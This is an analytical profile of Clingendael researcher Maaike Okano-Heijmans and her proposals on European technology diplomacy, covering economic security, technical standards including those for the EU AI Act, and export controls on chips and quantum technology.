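# Maaike Okano-Heijmans on technology diplomacy for the Netherlands and the European Union

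## Her work and her case for treating technology as foreign policy

Maaike Okano-Heijmans is a political scientist at the Clingendael Institute, a think tank in The Hague, where she leads the programme on the geopolitics of technology and digitalisation. She argues that the Netherlands and the European Union should treat technology, and now artificial intelligence (AI), as a matter of foreign policy. In her view, European governments have focused mostly on regulating technology and protecting it from rivals, and have done too little to win over the companies and countries whose cooperation they need. She wants them to use tools such as technical standards, AI partnerships with countries outside Europe, and coalitions around critical technologies, which are those that governments single out for their economic and military importance. Examples include advanced chips, AI and quantum technology.

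She came to the subject through economic diplomacy and East Asia. Her Clingendael profile, *Maaike Heijmans*, lists a master's degree from Waseda University in Tokyo, a job at the Japanese embassy in The Hague, and a 2012 doctorate from the University of Antwerp, with a thesis on economic diplomacy and a special focus on Japan. She joined Clingendael in 2006. Her work on China includes Clingendael's *Unpacking China's Digital Silk Road* (2020), a study of the digital side of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. She signed her publications Maaike Okano-Heijmans until late 2025 and signs as Maaike Heijmans in 2026.

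Much of this work is for government clients. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs commissioned *Strengthening digital economic security in Europe* (Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Kono, 2023), the fullest statement of her case, and *How Dutch companies deal with economic security* (Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp, 2025), which reports a survey of companies. Quantum Delta NL, the Dutch programme for quantum technology, collaborated on the survey. Okano-Heijmans also leads projects for the ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence under a multi-year research framework. The funding deserves some weight, because a ministry that pays for advice on a policy area is unlikely to hear that the area needs less policy. The reports are still not flattering to the government. The 2023 study remarks on the silence of Mark Rutte, then prime minister, and blames "government inaction" for how little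 companies and universities understood of the new policy.

### The terms

Technology diplomacy has no settled definition, but broadly it is the use of foreign policy to shape how states and companies develop, trade and govern technology. Denmark started the practice in 2017 by appointing an ambassador to the technology industry, and over two dozen countries have since appointed some kind of tech diplomat, according to Bjola and Kornprobst's *Studying Tech Diplomacy* (2025). The Australian and Estonian envoys concentrate on the rules of cyberspace, while those of Austria and the United Arab Emirates cultivate business ties with Silicon Valley. Bjola and Kornprobst include dealings with companies in their definition because they think expertise has given the large technology firms more power than most states have. They distinguish tech diplomacy from digital diplomacy, in which foreign ministries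 use social media and other online tools for their ordinary work.

Heijmans builds her case mainly on two related terms from Dutch and EU policy. One is economic security, the protection of an economy against coercion, harmful dependence and the loss of sensitive technology. Official definitions vary even within the Dutch government. The definition that the Ministry of Economic Affairs supplied for the 2025 survey covers the resilience of the economy and of business to risks from international economic activity and geopolitical developments. A letter to parliament from the Dutch government (2025) uses a narrower definition, which covers economic activities or instruments that states use or direct and that endanger national security. A firm that loses sales in a tariff war has an economic security problem under the ministry's definition, but under the letter's definition it has one only if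 the loss affects national security.

Open strategic autonomy is the EU's aim of being able to act on its own where it must while staying open to trade and cooperation. France had pressed for strategic autonomy, and the Netherlands helped add the word "open" by working with Spain to make the idea acceptable to trading nations. By October 2023 Okano-Heijmans and colleagues thought Brussels was abandoning the phrase, which they found only once in the 14 pages of the European Commission's new Economic Security Strategy. They advised the Dutch government to talk about "digital economic security" instead. The government published its agenda that month under the name "open strategic autonomy", and its 2025 letter still uses the phrase.

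### From regulator to player

The argument for involving diplomats starts from Europe's dependence on other countries. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues trace the change in European thinking to three shocks: the contest between the United States and China over technology, which sharpened from 2018; the Covid-19 pandemic; and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Governments began to treat decisions they had once left to purchasing departments as security questions. In the Netherlands, this happened with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in 2019, and by 2021 the Dutch government had told operators to remove its equipment from the core of their networks.

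Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors argue that Europe cannot reduce its digital risks alone, and that the Netherlands is even less able to. This is why they see a need for foreign policy, when a government worried about dependence could simply subsidise its own industry. Trade restrictions work better when more countries adopt them, so they have to be negotiated. So do supplies of raw materials and components from abroad, and access to the foreign customers that European technology companies need to grow.

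Dekker and Okano-Heijmans (2020) made an early version of the case in *Europe's Digital Decade?*, a report comparing European digital policy with that of the United States and Asian countries. They found the EU moving "slowly but steadily" from a power that mainly writes rules to one that also competes in the digital economy. Others made the same point that year, including Hobbs, who wrote more bluntly that "referees do not win the game" in *Europe's digital sovereignty*, a collection of essays from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

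The key example for Dekker and Okano-Heijmans was GAIA-X, a project that aimed to connect European providers of cloud computing (storage, software and computing power rented over the internet) under common rules. They called it a proactive alternative to the American and Chinese providers. Three and a half years later, Okano-Heijmans told the Dutch House of Representatives in a position paper, Clingendael's *The Netherlands and the EU* (2024), that a handful of American companies held 70 to 80 per cent of European cloud services and that it was too late to build a European equivalent. The paper does not mention GAIA-X. The 2020 report was right about the direction of policy, but it treated the project's launch as a change in the market.

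Her position paper drew on Clingendael's *Too late to act?* (2024), a policy brief she wrote with her colleague Alexandre Gomes, and its proposals are more modest than those of 2020. She wants governments to decide which data must stay under European control, such as court files, medical records and the trade secrets of advanced technology firms, and then to act as first customers for European suppliers. She argues that the American providers grew partly on public contracts, and in 2022 the Pentagon awarded four of them a deal worth $9 billion. Dutch and European public bodies were only then moving to the cloud, and she saw their contracts as a last chance to help European suppliers grow. Several of them might together offer a full package, which she likened to a department store.

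She concedes that European providers are neither the cheapest choice nor the easiest. Bert Hubert, an independent Dutch computing expert, was harsher, telling Computer Weekly that the home-grown offers would suit the website of a pigeon racing association but not the operations of a large bank. The EUISS, the EU's own security policy institute, reports that disagreement among member states has also stalled a common security certificate for cloud services. A later study from her institute, Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), does identify three workable routes to greater control and notes that some European organisations have already started. It also finds that Europe still depends on a small number of foreign providers.

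### Four tasks, and a complaint about balance

The 2023 report divides technology policy into four tasks. "Promote" means strengthening the economy through trade, investment and innovation. The Dutch state does this for quantum technology through Quantum Delta NL, much as in the 1980s it supported the company that became the chip-machine maker ASML. "Shape" means seeking constructive influence abroad through diplomacy and rule-making. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues suggest that the Netherlands use its strength in cybersecurity to help create international standards. "Regulate" means providing the legal basis, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does for personal data. "Protect" means reducing dependencies and weak points. Under the Vifo Act, in force since June 2023, the Dutch government can review investments, mergers and takeovers that might endanger national security. Export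 controls are also part of this task.

In the report, Shape mostly serves Promote, and Regulate mostly serves Protect. The two pairs overlap, and the report's own inventory of EU measures puts the AI Act and the Critical Raw Materials Act in both. The scheme is therefore weak as a classification, but it works better as a checklist because it shows when a policy is lopsided. The report's main finding is that European policy was lopsided, as governments had adopted Protect measures quickly while concrete steps on Promote and Shape lagged, especially outside Europe.

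The two halves also affect each other. Investment screening makes it harder for a promising start-up to raise money from abroad, so a government that screens more has a reason to provide more capital at home. The Netherlands had stayed out of the European Tech Champions Initiative, a fund launched in February 2023 to help such companies grow without leaving Europe. Heijmans and her co-authors understood the Dutch dislike of such funds and preferred deeper reforms of banking, visas and education, but they considered the funds "a necessary short-term evil" until those reforms were made.

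Heijmans had made the complaint more sharply that June, days after the Commission presented its Economic Security Strategy. Her Clingendael op-ed with Gomes, *The European Union is unwisely defensive in its economic security*, welcomed the strategy as a milestone but faulted it for offering so little to companies and to emerging economies such as South Africa, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Companies have to carry out economic security in their daily operations, and Heijmans and Gomes warned that without these companies' investment abroad, emerging economies would build their digital infrastructure with Chinese money and on Chinese principles. They also questioned the EU's credibility, since it had criticised France and Japan for protectionist industrial policies only a few years earlier and now seemed to ignore the same criticism of itself.

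The 2025 survey supports the part about companies. Of the respondents, 54 per cent knew the term economic security, and 87 per cent saw risks for their own business once they had read the ministry's definition. Only a third knew of government services such as the help desk for entrepreneurs. The sample is small. Ninety companies started the questionnaire and 67 finished it, and Okano-Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish how representative it is. They compare the 54 per cent who knew the term with 99 per cent in a Japanese survey, but Japan has had a law on economic security since 2022, and more than a third of the Dutch respondents were firms with fewer than 50 employees. Among large Dutch companies, 70 per cent knew the term.

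Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, accepts that the EU should not limit itself to reactive policies, but it warns against overcorrecting and wants proactive policies to rest on thorough risk assessments. Such assessments matter for Okano-Heijmans's programme because subsidies and foreign projects are easy to justify in the name of security and hard to end.

Her terms have since moved closer to those of the European Commission, whose strategy uses promote, protect and partner. The 2023 report treats Partner as another name for Shape, but Shape was about influencing other countries' rules and choices, which a partnership can leave unchanged. The Dutch government's 2025 letter, for example, lists agreements on raw materials under Partner, and their purpose is secure supply. Regulate no longer has its own heading. Clingendael's *De-risking by promoting digital solutions for green tech*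 (2024) and *Exploring Economic Security Toolkits* (2025) already use Promote, Protect and Partner. The 2025 study, which Heijmans wrote with Floor Stoelinga and Tobias Koster, compares eleven countries. It keeps the scheme but shifts attention to coordination, and presents Japan's Economic Security Council and Finland's close work with business as models for a more cohesive Dutch approach.

Dutch policy has become less one-sided on paper. The 2025 letter lists seven initiatives in preparation under Protect, seven under Promote and four under Partner, one of which is more dialogue with business. These counts don't measure money or results, but they fit her view that the policy puts relations with outsiders last.

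### Who decides in The Hague

Part of the difficulty is administrative. The Netherlands has sent innovation attachés to its embassies since 1953 to look for research partners and opportunities for Dutch companies. According to Dialogic's *Policy advice Innovation Attaché network* (2025), the Ministry of Economic Affairs directs their work, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs has a secondary say, and a government agency runs daily operations. Cyber diplomats belong to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which has been adding posts under its cyber strategy for 2023–2028, according to Clingendael, whose academy helped train them. Since 2023, about eighteen embassies have also had economic security diplomats, and some have education and science attachés who deal with leaks of sensitive research. An embassy in a country like South Korea may need all of these people to understand a single chip company.

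Responsibility is also divided at the top of government. Two ministers and a state secretary, for Economic Affairs, Justice and Foreign Trade, signed the 2025 letter on economic security, also on behalf of Defence and Education. These departments have different aims. An innovation attaché succeeds by setting up joint research projects, but a colleague responsible for economic security may have good reason to stop some of them.

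Okano-Heijmans and colleagues propose putting a powerful minister, or a commissioner at EU level, in charge of the whole field to oversee the departments without duplicating their work. In 2026 the Dutch government created a ministerial post for the digital economy and sovereignty. Judging by its title, the post is narrower than the one they described, which also covered trade restrictions and projects in developing countries. In their 2023 report, they also recommend a standing forum where companies can respond to measures before they take effect, and more staff abroad who understand how to finance large infrastructure projects. They further propose a database that matches European strengths with local needs, because an EU official had told them that the Union was better at identifying its own priorities than those of others.

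A commissioner with such powers would meet resistance. *Governing Economic Security*, from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), argues that economic security favours central steering of the market, but member states are reluctant to give the Commission that power. It suggests giving member states a larger part in the work and building capacity in smaller groups of countries. Calcara and Doppen (2026) also see a risk in the present arrangement, because divergent national rules on investment screening and export controls could fragment the single market and weaken the EU's position against larger powers.

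Some advocates of technology diplomacy would start instead with a single ambassador or a single strategy. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Leaders' Guide to Building a Tech-Forward Foreign Policy* (2022) sets out the options. A technology ambassador gives a small country better access to the heads of large companies. A network of specialists covers more places and is easier to rearrange, but it costs more and needs strong central coordination. A written strategy for technology in foreign policy is meant to set priorities that every department can follow. The institute does not recommend one model for all countries. Denmark's experience suggests some caution about appointing an ambassador, since Casper Klynge, the first to hold the post, struggled to get companies in San Francisco to engage with him meaningfully.

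The Netherlands already has the network but lacks coordination. An ambassador might make useful contacts in California but would have no authority over attachés who answer to another ministry. A single strategy would address the problem better, provided it states which takes priority when research cooperation and security conflict. Dialogic gives similar advice on a smaller scale, asking the Ministry of Economic Affairs to clarify what its international innovation strategy is and how it fits into the ministry's wider plans.

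## How technical standards are made and why she wants Europe to contest them

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or sets out how to test them. Okano-Heijmans's 2023 report mentioned standards under "Shape", and in 2025 she and four co-authors, led by Alexandre Ferreira Gomes, published a study devoted to them. *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics* argues that China uses standards as an instrument of industrial and foreign policy, while European governments mostly leave them to technicians. The team wrote it for a China research network funded by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

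### From proposal to law

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most industrial products, a national standards body usually starts the process by proposing a topic. A technical committee takes on the work, and one national body runs the committee's secretariat, which gives that body some influence over the agenda. Experts, most of them company employees, write the drafts. The national bodies then comment and vote, and ISO publishes the result. The process can take up to three years. According to Ferreira Gomes and colleagues, a draft is very hard to change once discussion and voting begin, so the people who settle the scope and definitions at the start have an advantage.

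The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same for electrical goods, also with one national body per country. Governments themselves vote only at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, where each has one vote. Europe has three official bodies. National bodies vote in CEN, which covers most sectors, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering. Larger countries have more votes in both. In ETSI, the telecoms body, companies are members and vote directly. Industry-led groups do much of the standards work for the internet and mobile networks. They include the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which decides by "rough consensus", and 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks.

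Companies have a large say even where countries vote. They pay an annual subscription to their national body (NEN in the Netherlands) and cover the wages and travel of the experts they send. An ISO meeting can last three or four days, so sending an expert is a serious expense for a small firm.

ISO standards are not binding in themselves. They spread when customers ask for them, public buyers require them or laws refer to them. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. In the EU, the Commission can ask the three European standards bodies for a standard, and about a fifth of their output starts this way. If the Commission cites the resulting text in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a "harmonised standard", and authorities must presume that a product which meets it also meets the law.

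The USB-C charging port went through all of these stages. An industry consortium designed it, the IEC adopted it, and CENELEC turned it into a European standard at the Commission's request. A 2022 directive made the port compulsory for phones and tablets from 2024 and for laptops from 2026. Manufacturers that already used USB-C had little to change, but Apple had to redesign the iPhone and give up its Lightning port, for which accessory makers had paid it licence fees.

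A company whose patented invention is part of a standard can collect royalties from everyone who applies the standard. In 2018, 3GPP approved polar codes, an error-correction method that Huawei had backed, for part of the 5G standard. Some assessments now rank China second only to the American company Qualcomm in patents essential to 5G, according to *Shaping next generation technology*, an analysis by the Indian research group ORCA.

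### How China organises the work

The Standardisation Administration of China sets the country's standards strategy and represents it in ISO and the IEC, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology represents it in the ITU. Institutes attached to the ministries develop many of the standards. A reform in 2018 gave legal status to standards written by industry associations and left the Standardisation Administration in charge of all compulsory ones. The state needed the companies' expertise and kept control of fields such as AI and quantum technology, so Ferreira Gomes and colleagues don't see the reform as a retreat by the state. They call the method "orchestration", meaning that the government steers companies towards its goals without doing the work itself.

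China's central and regional authorities reportedly also pay companies that lead the development of a standard. About 870 Chinese "mirror committees" follow the committees of ISO and the IEC and settle a national position before each vote. China has translated its standards and promoted them abroad through the Belt and Road Initiative, and by September 2019 it had signed 90 cooperation agreements with 52 countries and regions. The authors expect countries that adopt Chinese specifications to support them later in international bodies. That is plausible, but they offer no voting records to show it.

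By their figures, China took part in 778 ISO committees in March 2025, more than any other country, compared with 721 for Germany and 454 for the Netherlands. Germany held 134 secretariats, the United States 92, China 90, France 82 and the Netherlands 10. The text describes China as second, although its own table puts it third. At the ITU, Chinese companies submitted 830 specifications for wired communications in 2019, more than the next three countries combined. The text also says that China has increased its proposals to ISO and the IEC by 20 per cent every year since 2020, but the source it cites dates from 2021 and cannot show a trend of several years.

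Telecommunications is the first of the paper's two cases. China developed its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, partly to shield its home market from foreign competitors. The ITU and 3GPP both accepted it, and although it never caught on abroad, Chinese companies learned how the standards process worked. By the 5G generation, Huawei was a major contributor. In 2019 it led an attempt at the ITU to introduce a "New Internet Protocol", which critics feared would make the internet less open and easier to control centrally. The proposal stalled because of political resistance and a lack of technical detail. The paper still treats it as a warning, since Chinese companies, institutes and officials had worked together on it and could do so again on 6G.

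The second case is chips for electric vehicles, many of which are older and simpler than the processors used for AI. China plans 70 national standards for automotive chips by 2030. In 2024 its industry ministry set up an alliance of Chinese carmakers, chipmakers and research bodies that admits no foreign companies. The alliance's main purpose is to reduce imports, but according to the paper it probably coordinates work on standards too. Chinese companies, meanwhile, can join European standards bodies fairly easily. The Netherlands has a direct interest because NXP, a large supplier of automotive chips, has its headquarters in Eindhoven, yet the Dutch are underrepresented in the relevant committees.

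### What they find wrong in Europe

In 2022 the Commission published a standardisation strategy, in which it promised to identify needs earlier in fields such as chips and hydrogen, improve the governance of the European standards bodies, strengthen Europe's role abroad, connect research with standards and train new experts. Some of this happened. ETSI gave national bodies more control after complaints about the influence of American and Chinese companies, and the Commission created a High-Level Forum with 55 members to set priorities.

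Ferreira Gomes and colleagues welcome the strategy but find that it lacks means of enforcement and coordination. It relies on the member states, most of which have made no substantial plans or investments of their own. The forum was supposed to meet twice a year but did not meet in 2024. European national bodies often vote differently from one another and take longer than China to reach a position.

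The shortage of time may matter even more. Standards work is a full-time job in China but a side project in the Netherlands, so Dutch committee members often have time to attend and vote but not to draft. Interest at home tends to pick up when voting starts, too late to change much. The Dutch government helps pay for standards in areas such as building codes, but gives little guidance in fields that may matter more strategically. Rem Korteweg, a Clingendael colleague who works on trade, likewise finds that the EU's mix of public and private standard-setting has legitimacy and expertise but struggles to keep pace.

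The main recommendations of the 2025 study are as follows.

| Recommendation | Who would act |
|---|---|
| Make standards part of industrial policy, with goals agreed with companies and researchers | Dutch government and the EU |
| Identify the fields where Europe is strong and concentrate money there | Commission and member states |
| Appoint envoys to lead negotiations on standards | Member states |
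| Meet every year to agree on priorities | Commission and willing member states |
| Set up teams for early work on scope, definitions and roadmaps | The Netherlands and other member states |
| Study up to five important international committees to learn what participation costs and achieves | The Netherlands |
| Create a national forum on standards | Dutch government, industry and academia |
| Help companies such as NXP obtain leading committee posts | The Netherlands |
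| Monitor Chinese proposals and drafts | "Europe", with no body named |
| Work with Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom | The EU and member states |
| Publish documents and participants' names, and assess effects on human rights | Standards bodies, at the urging of member states |

The authors do not estimate what any of this would cost. They accept that Europe has to choose between fields, and advise against spending on those where China is already far ahead, such as solar panels.

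### Do posts and proposals bring influence?

Counts of posts and proposals measure effort better than influence. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues concede that participation guarantees nothing, and that only a closer look at individual committees would show how strategic China's posts are. Practitioners have also complained that China rewards quantity over quality, and that the flood of submissions can slow committees down. The counts don't make Europe look weak either, since Germany and France together hold more than twice as many ISO secretariats as China. The paper's case therefore depends on the claim that Europeans use their posts badly.

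Chinese-backed proposals have had mixed results too. TD-SCDMA won official approval but found few users abroad, and the New Internet Protocol failed despite Huawei's backing. Polar codes were adopted for 5G by a body in which companies negotiate over technology they intend to build. These examples suggest that good engineering and early drafting matter more than the number of proposals. In *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies*, Voo and Creemers (2021) had already called for a more detailed assessment of China's influence, because so many organisations and companies take part in digital standards. Researchers could do this by tracing the clauses of finished standards back to the proposals they came from. The 2025 study doesn't attempt this, but the monitoring it recommends could supply the data.

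Some critics object to treating standards as geopolitics at all. *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, from the Brussels free-trade think tank ECIPE, defends standards that companies develop for the market and cautions against governments using them for political purposes. The danger is clearest in a body like the IETF, where one engineer with a sound technical objection can hold up a proposal that many others support. If delegates arrive with national instructions, such objections carry less weight, and rival blocs may end up with incompatible standards.

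Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors do not answer this objection directly, but they dispute that the process is neutral. They argue that companies with money and staff already dominate it, that the best technical solution doesn't always win, and that the public has little say. They also want Europe to keep working with Chinese institutes on automotive chips so that standards don't diverge. Their advice on voting is harder to defend. They want Europeans to agree informally on shared positions without breaching the rules on openness and neutrality, yet they note that the rules forbid aligning votes, though this still happens. Paying experts to spend more time on drafts would avoid this problem and would probably do more for Europe's influence.

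### The AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act is a recent test of Europe's capacity to set technical standards. It sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas where it requested standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

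The committee missed its first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. In May 2026 the Council and the Parliament amended the act to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the missing standards among the reasons. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, arrived in October 2026. The Commission announced on 19 October that the standard had been cited in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The other standards were still in development. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. For these it relies on a voluntary code of practice, which cannot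 give companies the same presumption that they comply with the law.

This supports the complaint that Europe is slow, although EN 18286 was faster than most European standards are on average. It took about three and a half years from request to citation, while the Commission puts the average at six. The original deadline allowed less than two years. The subject was also new. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that harmonised standards are a long-established tool for product safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Agreeing on a test for unfair treatment is much harder than agreeing on one for a faulty plug.

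JTC 21 could have saved time by borrowing more from abroad. By July 2026 the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC had published 44 standards and JTC 21 had published 18, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. But the European Commission found that the international standard for managing AI did not match the AI Act's goals and definitions, and JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and the IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which is written for trade unions. Developing its own standards gives Europe texts that fit its law, and companies that want to sell there have a reason to use them. The drawbacks are delay and possibly a second set of rules for firms that already follow the international standards.

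The committee's work is also hard for outsiders to follow. One complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of a working group, and later took the matter to the European Ombudsman. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, that CEN and CENELEC were private bodies and that the Commission was not responsible for how they worked. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman called on the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A year earlier, Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors had asked for participants' names to be published.

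The Commission has accepted much of the wider criticism. In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation that would set clearer deadlines, strengthen EU coordination in international bodies and cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. If a standard is late, the Commission could use "common specifications" instead. Its vice-president Stéphane Séjourné said that Europe must "set the rules, rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere" (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), a broadly favourable analysis from an open-source software group, notes that the plan includes a chief standardisation officer. SMEunited, which represents small firms, warned that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation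 Regulation*, 2026).

Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the regulation, and faster procedures won't by themselves give experts more time to draft. The main EU programme that pays Europeans to take part in international standards work has distributed just over €7 million among more than 900 people, according to the European Commission. That averages less than €8,000 each, far too little to fund the kind of full-time posts that Okano-Heijmans and her colleagues describe in China.

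## Coalitions on critical technologies and export controls

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge may leave a country. Okano-Heijmans's 2023 report placed them under "Protect", but she and Brigitte Dekker had already urged the EU to act on them in *The US–China trade–tech stand-off*, published in August 2019. The United States had begun to act alone against China in 2018, and European governments had to decide how far to follow. At the time, the Dutch government was reluctant even to let the European Commission coordinate a response.

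Dekker and Okano-Heijmans returned to the question in the Clingendael Institute's *Dealing with China on high-tech issues* in December 2020, a month before Joe Biden became president. They asked experts from the United States, Germany, France, Japan, India and Australia how Europe, America and like-minded Asian countries could respond together to a more assertive China. Three of the eight chapters came from think tanks in Washington.

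The editors saw an opportunity for closer cooperation, possibly through a "tech alliance", but they also saw two obstacles. Partners suspected one another of protectionism, and they disagreed about how to weigh business interests, individual interests and state security. The editors advised Europeans to learn from other countries, including Australia, and to explain better who was responsible for what in trade and technology, since this affects what each can contribute to an alliance.

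That advice was of little help when the United States acted alone. In October 2022 it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. In 2023 both announced controls that named no country but broadly matched the American ones.

### National licences and stalled regimes

In *Balancing openness, economic security and national security* (2024), Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Dekker asked how Europe could avoid a repeat with quantum technologies. These use the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales for sensing, communication and computing, and governments worry about their military uses and their use in code-breaking. The report was written for Quantum Delta NL, which has an interest in keeping export controls light.

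Each EU member state is solely responsible for its own national security, so each government grants or refuses export licences itself. The United States can therefore press the one government that licenses the machine it is concerned about, although the resulting deal may also hurt companies elsewhere in the EU. Commission officials discussed export controls with Washington in the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which first met in 2021, but they had no mandate to adopt controls and knew less about them than national officials did.

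Member states also have different interests. Some compete with each other commercially, and eastern and Nordic countries tend to accommodate Washington because they depend on American military power. The Netherlands came to see a European approach as protection against pressure from Washington and Beijing after its chip-machine maker ASML made it a target.

Governments have traditionally agreed on what to control in four international regimes. The most important one here is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues give three reasons why the regimes are stuck:

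- **Russia's membership.** Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia has a seat. Discussions of dual-use controls have reached deadlock.
- **The speed of private innovation.** The regimes date from a time when armed forces developed sensitive technology and civilians got it later, as with satellite navigation. Companies now sell products such as commercial drones before governments have considered their military uses.
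- **Intangible items.** A customs officer can inspect a machine at the border but not an algorithm or an AI model that someone sends over the internet. Wassenaar does list "intrusion software", but companies complain that it is extremely hard to define such software without also catching legitimate programs.

The purpose of controls has changed as well. In March 2023 the Dutch government listed three aims for its export controls: preserving the country's technological leadership, preventing military misuse and avoiding strategic dependence. Other countries may find it hard to tell the first from protectionism, which was one of the obstacles identified in the 2020 volume. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues propose discussing economic controls in the international regimes, but separately from controls on nuclear weapons and missiles, on which countries broadly agree.

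### Four scenarios for 2030

The study drew on interviews with Dutch and international experts on export controls and quantum technology, and on two workshops with them in November and December 2023. The workshop scenarios all included competition with China, but differed in how closely EU countries would cooperate by 2030 and whether the United States would cooperate with them or act alone.

| | The US acts alone | The US cooperates |
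|---|---|---|
| **EU countries act separately** | Washington presses governments one at a time, and the Netherlands has little power to resist | Washington treats the Netherlands as an equal, but their deals may harm industries in other EU countries |
| **EU countries coordinate** | The EU responds to American measures as a bloc, with the Netherlands in a leading role | The two sides give equal weight to the effects on American and European industry |

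Okano-Heijmans and colleagues consider the last scenario, in which both sides cooperate, the most desirable, and call it an "optimal but utopian vision for many". They find a lighter version more plausible, with somewhat more cooperation inside the EU and with Washington than in 2024. Even then, they expect the United States to keep negotiating with individual countries, which would lack the leverage to act independently. By their reasoning, separate action is likely if nothing changes. They ask whether the Netherlands would be "merely a US satellite state" in the scenario where it cooperates closely with Washington but the rest of the EU does not.

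These are the judgements of a group of experts, and the report does not state how many there were or how the authors chose them. The workshops assumed competition with China, so they could not explore what a deal between Washington and Beijing would mean for Europe. The scenarios are also inconsistent about licensing. It remains national in all four in the main text, but in the appendix the EU gains a larger mandate when its members coordinate. The authors think such a mandate is highly unlikely.

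### Technology holders first

Their main proposal is for "coalitions of technology holders", in which countries that are advanced in a particular technology would first agree among themselves on what to control, and then take their approach to the EU as a whole. A small group can move faster than 27 governments, and its members can share the blame if China or the United States objects. Countries with few specialists of their own could adopt controls that others had already worked out.

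Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, member states could already follow each other's export controls. A government that adopts a national control informs the others, and the Commission publishes it. Any other member state may then require a licence for the same item. By early 2024 the Netherlands was encouraging others to follow its controls on chip equipment in this way, and Spain was doing the same for quantum technology. The proposal doesn't explain how competing technology holders would settle a dispute.

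The authors also want the EU to use its digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Singapore and its technology council with India. The partners could share information, assess risks together and develop common rules, so that Europe could coordinate with countries besides the United States. With safeguards, more countries could join while a technology was still at an early stage.

Events have followed the two steps fairly closely. Six member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, adopted national quantum export controls, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, which reports on an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). EU-wide controls followed in November 2025. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that the EU's list then included, for the first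 time, items that the international regimes had not agreed on. The member states had endorsed these items, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. National governments still decide on each licence, but they now use a common list that includes quantum technology.

Europe's closer coordination owes little to the proposal. Spain adopted its quantum controls in May 2023 and France in February 2024, both before the report appeared. The national controls also closely followed those of the United States, which offered licence exceptions to countries with comparable rules, including the Netherlands, Japan and the United Kingdom. The exceptions gave governments a strong reason to align with Washington, whatever they discussed with each other or with the EU's digital partners.

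The new list does close a gap. The Quantum Insider reports that the British government refused Oxford Instruments a licence to export equipment to a quantum institute in Beijing. The institute reportedly bought dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum computers to near absolute zero, from the Finnish company Bluefors before Finland's controls were fully in force.

### Controls before there is a product

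Some researchers doubt that governments should control exports of quantum computers yet. *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing* (2025), an article in *Law, Technology and Humans*, points out that several countries restrict machines with specifications no one can yet achieve, such as 2,000 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). Because there is no useful product to export, the controls affect prototypes, equipment and exchanges between researchers. According to the article, lawmakers are responding more to stories about what quantum computers might do than to what engineers can build.

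Okano-Heijmans and colleagues share much of this concern. Nobody yet knows which companies will hold the choke points, the steps in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform. Early controls could therefore weaken European start-ups before they have customers, and they also make it harder to see what rivals are working on. She and her colleagues report that the expectation of controls was already discouraging Western researchers and companies from some joint projects. They recommend more openness for basic research, more caution once practical uses appear, and separate assessments of sensing, communication and computing. But they offer no test for when a technology has moved from basic research to practical use, which a licensing official would need.

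The argument for acting early is that the knowledge behind a product may already have spread by the time it reaches the market. Some rules also restrict research less than the article's argument implies. The American government, for example, replaced its usual licence requirement with record-keeping for foreign researchers working on quantum technology in the United States.

Another problem is that Chinese organisations began factory production of their own dilution refrigerators within two years of the first controls. *Export controls accelerate China's quantum supply chain*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the controls pushed Chinese laboratories to work with domestic suppliers. It also notes that China had supported those suppliers for years, so the controls probably sped up a change already under way. Either way, Bluefors and Oxford Instruments may permanently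 lose Chinese customers.

### Choke points and the case of ASML

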